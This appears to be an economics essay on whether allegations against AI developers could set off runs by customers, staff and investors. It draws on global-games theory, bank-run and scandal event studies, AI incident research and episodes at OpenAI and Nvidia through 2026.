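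If the public information becomes precise enough, the model goes back to having several possible outcomes. Angeletos and Werning, building on Morris and Shin, give the exact condition. Measure strength on a scale from 0 to 1, and let σ stand for the typical error of an estimate. There is always just one outcome only if

σ(private) ≤ √(2π) × σ(public)²

The square root of 2π is about 2.5, so if the public picture is typically wrong by 10 points, only one outcome is possible as long as private estimates are typically wrong by no more than 2.5 points. If better reporting cuts the public error to 5 points, private errors have to be below about 0.6 points for that to hold. Larkfield's customers, with errors of 2 points, no longer meet the condition. If the public estimate is between about 16% and 65%, they might all stay or all leave, and the state of the company doesn't determine which. So a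 detailed and accurate exposé of a developer's finances could make its fate harder to predict.

Public information also comes from customers and investors. Angeletos and Werning's main argument is that people in a crisis watch prices and each other. In the year before Argentina's collapse in 2001, the press reported the steady fall in bank deposits, and people making important decisions followed the figures closely. When a share price reflects what thousands of investors privately know, better private information also makes the price more informative, so it can make several outcomes possible again instead of ruling them out. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, its customers can check the price every day to see how worried investors are. A privately held developer's customers have no such price to check, though they may notice a wave of resignations.

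An allegation that nobody can check may be especially dangerous. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) concludes that when people don't know how reliable their information is, more of them choose the option whose payoff is certain. It also concludes that news of more ambiguous quality can trigger a crisis in which lenders refuse to renew a company's debt. For Larkfield's customers, leaving is the option with a certain payoff. If they can't tell whether the engineer saw the whole test or a fragment of it, they may be more likely to leave than if they could judge the claim.

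These models are hard to apply to a real company. In a 2007 presentation, *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin listed the main criticisms of their approach, including the question of what the noisy signals are in real life. Nobody can measure the typical error in a customer's private opinion of OpenAI, let alone compare it with the error in the press coverage. The models can show which changes make a run more likely, but they can't forecast one.

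### Who gains by leaving first?

All this assumes that staying is costly when others leave. That is true of some of a developer's supporters and not of others.

| Who | What they risk by staying while others leave | Does it pay to go early? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lenders | The developer repays those who leave first and defaults on the rest | Yes |
| Staff waiting to sell shares | Buyers cut their price or cancel, and colleagues take the best jobs elsewhere | Yes |
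| Investors in a funding round | Owning shares that are hard to sell in a company short of cash | Yes, until the money is paid |
| Business customers | Weeks without a working product if the service stops suddenly | Sometimes |
| Subscribers | Part of a month's fee and some saved conversations | Hardly ever |

Lenders most resemble the depositors in Diamond and Dybvig's model. If a developer has several loans falling due over the year and not enough cash to repay them all, the lenders whose loans fall due first may get everything back while the rest have to wait for repayment in bankruptcy court. A lender that fears this will refuse to renew its loan, which makes the cash shortage worse.

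Staff at a privately held developer often wait for the company to arrange a sale in which outside investors buy some of their shares. The sale gives them a reason to stay, but if many colleagues resign, the buyers may back out, which would remove that reason. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, most of the staff signed a public letter threatening to leave, so each person who signed could expect many colleagues to leave too.

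An investor in a funding round risks putting money in as everyone else pulls out. Contracts can reduce this risk by making each investor's commitment conditional on the round filling. This lowers c, and so lowers the strength the developer needs. But an investor that loses little by waiting may still wait to see what the others do, and a developer that needs the money this quarter can fail because everyone waited.

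Business customers are the hardest to classify. Marshall's survey found that many companies take weeks to replace a model, so a customer would be in trouble if Larkfield shut down overnight. It might also have to compete with other Larkfield customers for a rival's limited computing capacity. However, a bankrupt developer would probably keep operating, because its creditors would want the income. A customer that already uses a second supplier isn't necessarily less likely to leave, because the critical strength depends on the ratio of b to c. It loses less if Larkfield fails, but it also gives up less by leaving. If having a second supplier cuts c from 1 to 0.5 and b from 3 to 0.5, the critical strength rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

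Most subscribers have no reason to run. Someone paying $20 a month can keep using the service until the day it closes and then sign up with a competitor. With b at 3 and c at 0.1, the critical strength is about 0.03. If a rival's chatbot is just as good, b is also close to zero, and the subscriber has little reason to care what other people do. When many subscribers cancel after an allegation, they are much more likely to have changed their opinion or to want to make a point than to be afraid of being last.

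Some developers are also too strong for a run to matter much. Anthropic has enough cash to cover years of computing at its early 2026 rate, so its strength is close to 1 for now. Google's other businesses could support its AI models. A run is a bigger threat to a developer that needs to raise money again soon.

### What happened in real runs

In March 2023, depositors took $42 billion out of Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, according to Axios' *Twitter fueled run on Silicon Valley Bank, new paper finds* (2023). Much of the money belonged to technology start-ups, and influential people in the start-up community had been expressing alarm on Twitter.

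*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) compared US regional banks to test whether Twitter made a difference. Banks that people had discussed a lot on Twitter before the crisis lost 4.3 percentage points more of their share value during the run. A June 2023 draft put the gap at 6.6 points, so its size depends on how it is measured. Heavy discussion also went with larger withdrawals over the whole quarter, especially at banks already at risk of a run. The hour-by-hour results cover only share prices because hourly withdrawal figures aren't available, as Cookson and colleagues explained in a 2024 presentation.

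The amount of attention mattered, particularly when users shared posts widely, but negative posts did no extra damage. This fits the idea that people run because they can see that everyone else is watching. Tone may still carry some information. *Social Media Monitoring to Predict Bank Runs* (2026) analyzed 160,000 tweets and found that posts about Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which also failed that month, turned more negative before the runs.

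We know much more about individual depositors from a small bank in the Indian state of Gujarat, whose minute-by-minute records Iyer and Puri (2012) obtained for *Understanding Bank Runs*. In March 2001, the state's largest cooperative bank failed after lending heavily to stockbrokers without proper collateral. The small bank was another cooperative in the same city. Its exposure to the failed bank was 0.001% of its assets, it had nothing in the stock market, and no newspaper wrote about it. Depositors still ran on it for several days.

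But only about 5.7% of people with term deposits and 3% of those with ordinary accounts took their money out, and the run stopped by itself. Iyer and Puri note that other famous runs involved similarly small shares of depositors, including fewer than 5% at the US bank IndyMac in 2008. A developer whose strength is 0.4 could easily survive losses that small, unless the few who leave are its biggest customers.

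Depositors whose balances exceeded the insurance limit, then about $2,500, were far more likely to run than others. Customers who had been with the bank longer or had ever borrowed from it were less likely to run. Indian banks ask new customers for an introduction, so Iyer and Puri also knew who had introduced each depositor. A depositor was more likely to run when other people with the same introducer ran. This would be expected if people act on what others do, but friends also share rumors, so some depositors may have come to believe that the bank was in trouble.

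Six months after the panic, only 10% of the accounts that depositors had emptied or reduced were back to their previous balances, although the bank was sound and had survived.

These studies all start from a run, but studies that start from bank failures give a different picture. Correia, Luck and Verner (2024), in *Failing Banks*, traced US banks from 1863 onward. They found that failing banks typically had mounting losses and relied increasingly on expensive funding, and that simple figures from published accounts predicted failure well. This was also true before deposit insurance, when runs were common. They conclude that weak finances are almost always the underlying cause of bank failures.

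That is a serious objection to the idea that an allegation can destroy a healthy company. It is a weaker objection to the global-games account, in which only companies below the critical strength suffer a run. Whether the weak banks would have failed anyway remains in dispute. Their records can't settle this, because a bank of strength 0.24 that would have survived without a run looks much like one that would have failed regardless. For AI developers, the finding suggests checking the accounts before blaming the whistleblower. It is a less reliable guide to weaknesses that don't appear in the accounts, such as a dangerous flaw in a model.

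### Customers of failing carmakers

An AI developer's customers are more like car buyers than bank depositors. Depositors want their money back, but the developer's customers want a product that keeps working, just as car buyers need parts, repairs and a warranty for years after the sale.

Hortacsu, Matvos and colleagues (2013), in *Indirect Costs of Financial Distress in Durable Goods Industries*, studied used cars sold at wholesale auctions. They measured a carmaker's financial trouble by the price of credit default swaps, which insure against the company failing to pay its debts. When this price rose, the carmaker's used cars sold for less, and the drop was larger for cars with more years of use left. The carmaker had already built these cars, so its money problems couldn't have made them worse. Buyers paid less because they doubted the company would be around to support the cars. The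 estimated cost to General Motors and Ford was sometimes larger than their tax savings from borrowing.

Lower sales weaken the company further, which gives the next buyer more reason to worry. In an earlier paper, *Is an Automaker's Road to Bankruptcy Paved with Customers' Beliefs?* (2011), Hortacsu and colleagues modeled this loop and found that the same carmaker could end up in more than one equilibrium, like Diamond and Dybvig's bank.

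How much customers care about a company's future depends on what they buy. *Consumer Choice and Corporate Bankruptcy* (2023) found that learning of a company's bankruptcy cut what consumers would pay for its products by 18% to 35%. For airlines and shops, two-thirds of the drop came from worries about quality now, and one-third from worries about dealing with the company later. For carmakers, one-third came from worries about quality and two-thirds from worries about dealing with the company later. Like car buyers, companies that have built products on a developer's model have more reason to worry about the developer's future than chatbot subscribers, who are more like airline passengers.

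*Indirect Costs of Financial Distress*, a study in the Review of Finance, compared what the same business client bought from different suppliers. It used falls in local property prices to identify suppliers whose financial trouble was not caused by their products. The study found that clients cut their purchases from these suppliers by an extra 13%, and by more when switching was easier. Most of the business stayed, so this was well short of a run, but a developer with heavy computing commitments could find even a 13% shortfall hard to absorb.

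## What do share prices show about the cost of scandals and AI incidents?

Companies rarely publish how many customers they lost because of a scandal, but listed companies' share prices are public. In theory, a share price reflects everything investors expect the company to earn. If the price falls after an allegation, the fall should reflect the customer losses, fines and higher hiring costs that investors expect. Investors can be wrong about all of this, and a lower price doesn't show that any customers have left.

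Most of the evidence comes from outside AI. Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have been publicly traded for years, but AI models are only part of what they sell. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and OpenAI is still private.

### Calculating an abnormal return

Subtracting the market's own return gives the right abnormal return only if the share normally moves one for one with the market. Many shares don't, so researchers usually make the prediction with what they call the market model:

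predicted return = α + β × market return

Beta (β) is how far the share typically moves when the market moves by 1%, and alpha (α) is its typical daily return when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from past trading. Adding up the abnormal returns for a few days around the news gives the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR:

CAR = sum over the window of (actual return − α − β × market return)

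Suppose the listed shares of Larkfield, the invented developer, have an alpha of zero and a beta of 1.5, and the engineer's allegation comes out on a Tuesday.

| Day | Market | Larkfield | Predicted | Abnormal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | +0.2% | −1.0% | +0.3% | −1.3% |
| Tuesday | −2.0% | −9.0% | −3.0% | −6.0% |
| Wednesday | +1.0% | +0.5% | +1.5% | −1.0% |

The CAR is −8.3%. The window includes Monday in case the story leaked and Wednesday in case some investors were slow to react.

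Larkfield's shares also move for no obvious reason. If they typically end the day 2 percentage points away from the prediction, a three-day total will typically be off by about 3.5 points (2 × √3). A fall of 8.3% is 2.4 times that, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time. A fall of 3% could easily be chance, so researchers average over many events. With 100 unrelated events, the typical error in the average shrinks to about 0.35 points, small enough to detect an effect of 1%.

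### Where the method misleads

The market model removes only the effect of market-wide movements, so the CAR would also include investors' reaction to any other news about Larkfield on the same days. A longer window includes more of the slow reactions, but also more unrelated news.

Averaging helps less when the events are related. If 100 technology companies have incidents in the same week, and the correlation between any two companies' abnormal returns is only 0.05, the typical error in the average is about 2.4 times what the standard formula for independent events gives (the square root of 1 + 99 × 0.05). An effect that looks well established may then be no more than one bad week for technology shares. News also makes prices more volatile, so a researcher who measures normal noise from quiet months will underestimate the noise around an allegation.

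The choice of events can matter even more. Suppose 200 allegations against listed companies had no effect on share prices. If three-day returns varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, the ten largest falls would still average about 7%. People would remember those ten, so a researcher who built a list from famous scandals would find a large effect that didn't exist.

Comparing the accused company with its rivals instead of the whole market can also mislead, because the news may move the rivals' shares too. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), by Brattle, a consultancy that works on such lawsuits, gives an example of AI news affecting other companies. After Anthropic announced a product that could do legal tasks such as compliance tracking, shares fell in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which sell information and software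 to lawyers. An event study that used one of those companies as its benchmark that week would have given the wrong result.

### Fraud and whistleblowing

The largest losses in this literature follow accounting fraud. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 companies that US regulators pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. They added up the abnormal returns on the dates when news of the misconduct came out, from the first revelation through the investigation to the penalty. The shares fell by about 25% on average on the day of the first revelation, and the companies lost 38% of their value over all the dates combined.

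Part of this loss is the price returning to where it would have been with honest accounts. Karpoff and colleagues estimated that part, subtracted it along with the fines and legal settlements, and called the remainder the reputational penalty. For each dollar that false accounts had added to a company's value, the company lost that dollar, another $0.36 in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation. If false accounts had added $1 billion to Larkfield's value, it would lose about $4 billion when the truth came out, two-thirds of that loss because people would deal with the company on worse terms or not at all.

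The reputational penalty is what remains after subtracting the other two estimates, so it includes any errors in them and any temporary overreaction by investors. The sample contains only accusations solid enough for a regulator to act on, so it can't show what happens after a typical allegation, which may be vague or false.

In *Whistle-Blowing: Target Firm Characteristics and Economic Consequences*, Bowen, Call and Rajgopal (2010) studied what happened when employees' allegations of financial wrongdoing became public. Over five days, the accused companies' shares fell by 2.8% more than the market. When the allegation was that managers had manipulated reported earnings, the fall was 7.3%. The accused companies later had more restatements of their accounts, more shareholder lawsuits and worse business performance than similar companies, so investors were right to take the allegations seriously.

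The 2.8% and 7.3% are both far below the 25% for frauds that regulators went on to pursue. Some of the gap probably reflects doubt. If investors think an accusation has a 30% chance of being true, the share price should fall about 30% as much as it would for a proven case. Hindsight also explains some of the gap, because the 25% figure covers only cases that regulators later pursued, and those tend to be the worst.

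### Anonymous attacks by short sellers

Some accusers make money when the share price falls. Short sellers borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back at a lower price. This gives them a reason to exaggerate the allegations they publish, but also a reason to look for real frauds, and some have found them.

Mitts (2020), in *Short and Distort*, studied 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on mid-sized and large companies published between 2010 and 2017. The shares fell and then sharply recovered. Mitts linked the pattern to unusual trading in stock options, which suggests that the authors or people close to them bet on the fall and then on the recovery. When the market stopped believing a pseudonym, the author could switch to a new one. The mispricing totaled $20.1 billion, or about $12 million per attack, which is small for companies of this size.

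Most of the share-price loss in the first days after these attacks didn't last. The length of the period studied therefore matters particularly for weak allegations. A short period can make a temporary drop look like a lasting loss, while one long enough to include the recovery also includes weeks of other news that may have moved the price.

The average doesn't show whether a particular anonymous claim is true. An engineer at an AI developer may use a pseudonym to protect their job, without having bet on the share price. Customers also may not return even if the price recovers, since they would have to pay to switch a second time.

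### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

Several studies find that reputational penalties are large when misconduct harms the people and firms that deal with a company, such as its customers, staff, lenders and investors, and small or absent when it harms outsiders.

Reputational losses from scandals are easier to measure in the UK than in the US. US scandals usually come out piece by piece over months, so the share price has often moved before the penalty is known. The UK's financial regulators used to announce a case only when they imposed the penalty, so investors learned of the misconduct and the fine at the same moment. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) used these announcements and found that firms' reputational losses averaged nearly nine times the fine. The losses came from cases in which the firm had wronged its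 customers or investors. The study found no reputational loss where the firm had harmed third parties.

Pollution is the standard example of harm to outsiders. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) examined hundreds of cases in which listed US companies had broken environmental rules. The companies lost about as much market value as they had to pay in fines, damages and clean-up costs, so investors seemed to expect little loss beyond those costs.

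A customer who learns that a bank cheated other customers expects to be cheated too, and so demands better terms or leaves. A customer who learns that a paint manufacturer polluted a river may disapprove, but the paint is as good as before, and disapproval alone evidently doesn't drive away enough business for investors to notice.

If AI developers follow the same pattern, the effect of a safety allegation should depend on who is in danger. A claim that Larkfield's model leaks its business customers' files concerns harm to the people who pay the company. A claim that criminals use the model to defraud strangers mostly doesn't, and investors may react little to it unless they expect a fine. Share prices may react least to the most serious allegations, such as that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because everybody would be in danger. Customers would be at no more risk than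 anyone else, and switching to a rival wouldn't make them safer.

An allegation of a cover-up might cost a developer more than an allegation of the same danger without one. If the engineer says that Larkfield hid a failed weapons test, the danger falls on the public, but customers also learn that the company may hide things from them. A bank that relies on Larkfield's statements about data security could reasonably trust those less too. Neither the British nor the environmental study tests whether cover-ups cost companies more.

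Governments can also penalize a company for harming outsiders, through fines, lawsuits or bans, and the environmental cases show that investors react to those penalties. Some of the people and firms an AI developer deals with also care a lot about outsiders. An engineer who joined Larkfield because it promised to be careful may leave over a danger to strangers, and would be hard to replace in a field where good researchers are scarce. The financial firms and polluters in these studies probably had fewer such employees.

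### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks, like AI incidents, involve technical failures that outsiders struggle to judge, and there have been enough attacks on listed companies to study the effects statistically. Early studies generally found that attacks lowered share prices.

Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, tested whether that finding holds up despite the statistical problems. They took incidents at US-listed companies from 2012 to 2022 and measured abnormal returns around the first news of each. In an earlier version, *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024), Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues started with 106,248 headlines that a news service had tagged as cybercrime news, filtered them down to incidents at 119 companies, and used a three-day window.

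The average abnormal return was −0.89%. Under the standard calculation, this was highly significant and implied that cyberattacks had caused a total loss of $277 billion in market value over the period. Maréchal and colleagues then corrected for related events and more volatile prices. Companies that suffer attacks tend to be alike, so their shares move together, and a big attack can affect the whole market. After the corrections, the best estimate was still a loss of about 0.9%, but it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, so cyberattacks may cost shareholders nothing on average.

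Maréchal and colleagues did find losses for some kinds of incident. Data breaches cost companies an average of 1.3% of their market value, or $1.9 billion, and incidents at healthcare companies cost 5.2%. The study found no significant effect for ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's computers and demand payment. This fits the pattern of counterparty harm, because a data breach exposes customers while ransomware mainly disrupts the company attacked. The paper also reports that a 2003 study by Campbell, Gordon and others found significant losses only for breaches that exposed confidential data. The earlier result makes the data breach finding somewhat more credible, because the newer study tested many subgroups and a few can look significant by chance.

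*The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) also found larger share price falls at companies that the public expects to protect people's data. A study by Lending, Minnick and Schorno, reviewed by Maréchal and colleagues, found that after a data breach banks lost deposits and other companies lost sales, which suggests that some customers left.

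*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) covers 54 reports of serious cyber incidents that 36 companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The shares fell by 3.07% on average from the day before the filing to five trading days after it. This estimate is less reliable than some others in this area because it uses raw price changes, so any fall in the market during those days counts as an effect of the incident. The calculation also treats reports from the same company as unrelated, although 15 of the companies filed more than one.

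Block also found that small companies lost 7.49% while larger ones gained 0.43%. Size may explain the gap, since one attack can do more damage to a small company. But the study sorted companies by their value at the time of the research, not before the incident, so a company whose shares had collapsed after an attack was more likely to count as small. This would produce such a gap even if size made no difference.

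### AI incidents

Researchers have only recently begun to run event studies of AI failures. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined 120 cases in which a listed company's AI service failed. Share prices fell on average, and fell further at small companies and in more recent years. Accuracy failures did the most harm, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

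This order is roughly what we would expect from the counterparty studies. An inaccurate service lets down its users, whereas an unfair one often harms people who never chose it, such as job applicants that an employer's software rejects. Privacy fits less well, because a leak of users' data harms customers directly but ranks third.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger average short-term loss of 21.04%, based on five US financial companies. That is close to the 25% that Karpoff and colleagues found on the day an accounting fraud came to light, and more than 20 times the average for cyberattacks.

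Ordinary price movements can't explain an average loss of about 21%. If each company's three-day return were typically off by 3.5 points, the average of five would be off by only about 1.6. Something bad must have happened to at least one of the companies, but it may not have been the AI incident. The five losses add up to about 105 points, so if four of the companies had lost 3% each, the fifth must have lost 93%. Durongkadej and colleagues also found that the companies with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flows than those without. The incidents may have caused that weakness, but it's at least as likely that the companies were already in trouble, and that shares in such companies fall hard on any bad news. They estimated that shares in the rest of the financial industry fell 0.13% over three days, which is less than an industry often moves in an hour.

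The 21% figure is best read as a description of five cases. It would be a mistake to apply it to banks in general, and a bigger one to apply it to AI developers.

Jiang, Neyland and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence: Problems and bias*, found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk to investors. The warning may explain this, since investors may have marked the shares down when they read it. But a company that writes careful warnings may also be larger or better run, so its shares might have fallen less anyway.

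The warnings are becoming less informative. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports that 72% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a significant risk in their 2025 annual reports, up from 12% in 2023. It also notes that after regulators issued guidance on cybersecurity disclosure in 2011, companies began to mention cyber risk whether or not they were particularly exposed to it, and the link between the warnings and later breaches weakened. If every company discloses the same AI risks in similar words, investors can't use the disclosures to tell which companies are riskier, and the effect that Jiang and colleagues found could fade.

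Allmendinger and colleagues also matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. The filings had covered the type of risk in 67% of cases in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but in only 2% of cases of harm to society, such as damage to the news media or to elections. US law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, so the gap suggests that companies don't expect harm to the public to cost their shareholders much. They may be wrong about this, and the study has no data on what the incidents cost.

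Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents, and event studies work badly for companies this big. If an incident costs a $3 trillion company $1 billion, its shares should fall by 0.03%, but they often move by 1% or more on a day without news. No event study of that single incident could detect the cost. OpenAI would be more informative because it depends far more on AI than these five companies, and Allmendinger and colleagues link it to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. But it has no public share price.

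Ceccarelli and Wang Renjie (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied whether investors react to AI risk in general. They treated the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the moment when investors learned how powerful such systems were, and compared companies by their ESG scores, which rate how well they handle environmental, social and governance matters. In the two weeks after the release, shares in low-scoring companies did 4 percentage points worse than shares in high-scoring ones, after allowing for how much each company stood to gain from AI. Data privacy and security explained most of the difference. Option prices also showed that investors had become more worried about large losses at low-scoring companies.

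The result is interesting, but it rests on one date. Anything else that hurt companies with low scores in those two weeks would have produced the same pattern. The thousands of companies in the sample don't help, because they were all measured over the same period.

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, avoided that problem by using ten years of news. Shen sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk by topic and tested whether investors demand a higher return for holding shares that are sensitive to news on each topic. They reliably did so only for misinformation. The shares most sensitive to that topic earned about half a percentage point more per month than the least sensitive, after adjusting for other risks. But investors may not have been worried about misinformation itself, because coverage of the topic peaked mostly with news about AI policy,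 such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. Shen thinks the extra return compensates investors for uncertainty about regulation.

News about privacy and security, deliberate misuse and social harm had no reliable effect of this sort. An investor who owns hundreds of companies loses little from a scandal at one of them, and so has little reason to demand a higher return in advance. Investors may still react when such a problem hits a particular company.

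### Nvidia in the autumn of 2026

The cost of a single allegation is hard to work out from share prices. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 25% after the New York Times report about Jensen Huang in late October, but they were already falling. They had peaked more than three weeks before the report (Morgan, 2026, *Nvidia Falls 32% in Nvidia Share Price Sell-off After Oct. 6 Peak*). On October 22, a week before it, they were trading at about $212 (Kearing, 2026, *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Stock Falls 4.4%*), about 13% below the year's high of $243.37 (IANS, 2026, *Nvidia loses $1.57 trillion in market value amid AI growth fears*).

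The first reaction to the report also seems to have been small. IANS gives a closing price of $178.67 on November 9, after a fall of 14% in a week, so the shares must have been at about $208 on November 2. By then, investors had had two full trading days to absorb the report, and the price was only about 2% lower than it had been on October 22. (The shares could have risen and fallen back in between.)

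Most of the loss came later, when there was a lot of other news. On November 5, Nvidia was down 7.64% during trading as investors sold AI and chip shares broadly, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges Nearly 8% in Steepest Drop Since April 2025* (2026). Huang left the company the following week, and Pandey puts that week's fall at 13%. IANS blames worries about AI spending as well as the scrutiny of Huang.

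The market model can remove some of the general slump, but the result depends heavily on the beta used. On November 19, Nvidia fell 3.3% and the S&P 500 fell 2.02%, according to Semblen's *AI and chip stocks fall before Nvidia earnings*. With a beta of 1, the abnormal return was −1.3%, which can look like continuing damage from the scandal. With a beta of 1.8, the model predicts a fall of 3.6%, so Nvidia did slightly better than expected, which can look like a small recovery.

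Nvidia is also big enough to move the market it is measured against. If it made up 7% of an index, a 10% fall in its shares would pull the index down by 0.7% even if no other share moved. With a beta of 1.8, the model would attribute about 1.3 points of Nvidia's fall to the market. If the news about Nvidia also scared investors away from other chip companies, the model would subtract even more of the damage.

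The fall in the share price after Huang's departure is part of what the allegation cost only if he left because of the report, and a better beta or benchmark wouldn't settle whether he did. Someone who counts only the first two trading days could conclude that the report did little harm, while someone who counts everything up to mid-November could blame it for a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars.

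The company's sales also don't show whether customers cared about the scandal. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026) mentions the November fall alongside a 103% year-on-year rise in quarterly revenue, but that quarter ended in late October, before the report about the scandal came out.

### Studying a newly listed developer

Now that Anthropic is listed, researchers will eventually be able to run event studies on a company that makes its money from AI models, but they will first need a record of its ordinary trading. The first day is a poor guide to that, since by Semblen's figures the shares fell 13% from their opening price of $111.50 by the close, as much as Nvidia's fell in the week Huang left.

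Researchers who want a full year of trading data to estimate alpha and beta will have to wait until November 2027. Until then, they could use the beta of similar listed companies, but the closest ones, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, make most of their money from other things, and their shares probably react much less to news about AI.

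## What did customers, employees and investors do when AI developers were accused?

Most of the well-documented accusations against AI developers concern OpenAI. Its shares don't trade publicly, so the evidence has to come from who left, who threatened to leave and who carried on as before. Seven episodes between November 2023 and September 2026 attracted wide press coverage. Almost nothing happened after several of them, so they are a fairer sample than a list of famous collapses. But all seven made headlines, and an ordinary allegation probably has less effect.

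### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board gave no examples.

OpenAI's customers reacted within two days. The Information reported, citing one unnamed person, that more than 100 of them contacted Anthropic over the weekend. Others approached Google and Cohere, a smaller rival. Many considered Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which also sells OpenAI's models. A customer that moves to Azure to keep using the same model is worried that OpenAI will stop operating, and can't be very worried that the model is unsafe.

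On Monday, staff threatened in a public letter to resign and join Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board stepped down and brought Altman back. By the end of the day, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a board member had helped to dismiss Altman and now publicly regretted it.

Late on Tuesday, four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Nearly all the staff stayed. Before the crisis, OpenAI had been arranging for outside investors to buy some of its employees' shares. That sale was in doubt during the crisis, but it went ahead a few months later and valued the company at more than $80 billion. Nobody has published how many of the customers who contacted rivals moved to them. Contacting a rival takes little effort. OpenAI had also said earlier that month that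 two million developers were using its models, so even 100 departures might have made little difference, unless they were very large customers.

The staff's behavior fits the run model well in some ways. Without most of its researchers, OpenAI would have been a bad place to work and its shares would have been worth little, so each employee had good reason to care what the others did. Microsoft's job offer also made leaving easier, just as a rival's offer of switching help raised the strength Larkfield needed.

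The allegation didn't make the staff distrust the company. They mostly sided with the man the board had accused, and they threatened the board with resignation. They also set terms for staying, which depositors in a bank run can't do. Signing such a threat carries little risk when it may well succeed, so we can't tell from the letter how many people would have left if the board had refused.

The allegation is still in dispute. A law firm hired by OpenAI reviewed Altman's dismissal and concluded in March 2024 that it had followed a breakdown in trust, but that his conduct had not required it. The new board then expressed full confidence in him. In May 2024 Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed him, gave a much fuller account. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she accused Altman of withholding information from the board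 for years and "in some cases outright lying" to it, and that she said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

Toner's account contained far more evidence than the board's single vague sentence, yet customers and staff did not rush to leave after it. This may be partly because people had already had six months to make up their minds about the dismissal. But the comparison suggests that customers in 2023 were frightened more by the company losing its chief executive, and possibly everyone else, than by the accusation.

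### The resignations and open letter of 2024

Toner's interview came at the end of a bad month for OpenAI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how people could control AI far more capable than themselves, resigned and wrote on May 17 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that management had not given his team the promised resources. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly thanked him the next day and defended the company's approach. OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic on May 28.

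Vox then reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI, and could lose their vested shares if they broke it. Daniel Kokotajlo, another safety researcher, said he had given up his shares to avoid being bound by it. Altman admitted the clause existed but said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. He said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI released former employees from the agreements later that month. Around the same time, the actress Scarlett Johansson said she suspected OpenAI of imitating her voice in a new product after she had refused to take part. The company disputed this but stopped using the voice.

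On June 4, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter. They argued that AI developers had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that confidentiality agreements kept the people who knew most about the risks from speaking. They asked for a right to warn the public. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate about the technology was important.

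OpenAI changed its contracts within days of the Vox report, but customers and investors barely reacted. In August 2024, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 200 million weekly users, twice as many as the previous November. In October, investors put $6.6 billion into the company at a valuation of $157 billion, nearly double its valuation around the time of the board crisis.

The order of events also differs from that in the models. Leike and Kokotajlo lost confidence over months of working inside the company, and the allegation came out of their departure rather than causing it. Colleagues may have left the team partly because others were leaving, since a safety researcher can do little alone, but no record of individual decisions is good enough to test this. The open letter gave customers even less to react to. Its signatories complained about the rules for the whole industry and didn't report a particular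 hidden danger, so a customer who believed every word had no reason to prefer another developer.

### The boycott over the Pentagon contract

In February 2026, soon after the US government broke with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use, OpenAI announced its own contract with the Pentagon. Critics accused OpenAI of accepting what Anthropic had refused. OpenAI answered that its agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Futurism, Altman later called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy". The dispute was over whether OpenAI had behaved badly, since nobody disputed that the contract existed.

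Users reacted on the same day. Sensor Tower, a company that estimates mobile app use, published its figures in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026).

| Measure | Change | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT uninstalls, US, February 28 | +295% | The day before |
| ChatGPT one-star reviews, February 28 | +775% | The day before |
| ChatGPT daily users, US, February 28 | −13% | The day before |
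| ChatGPT daily users, US | −2% | The previous week |
| ChatGPT daily users, worldwide, March 2 | +3% | The day before |
| Claude downloads, US, February 28 | +51% | The day before |
| Claude daily users, worldwide, March 2 | +10% | The day before |

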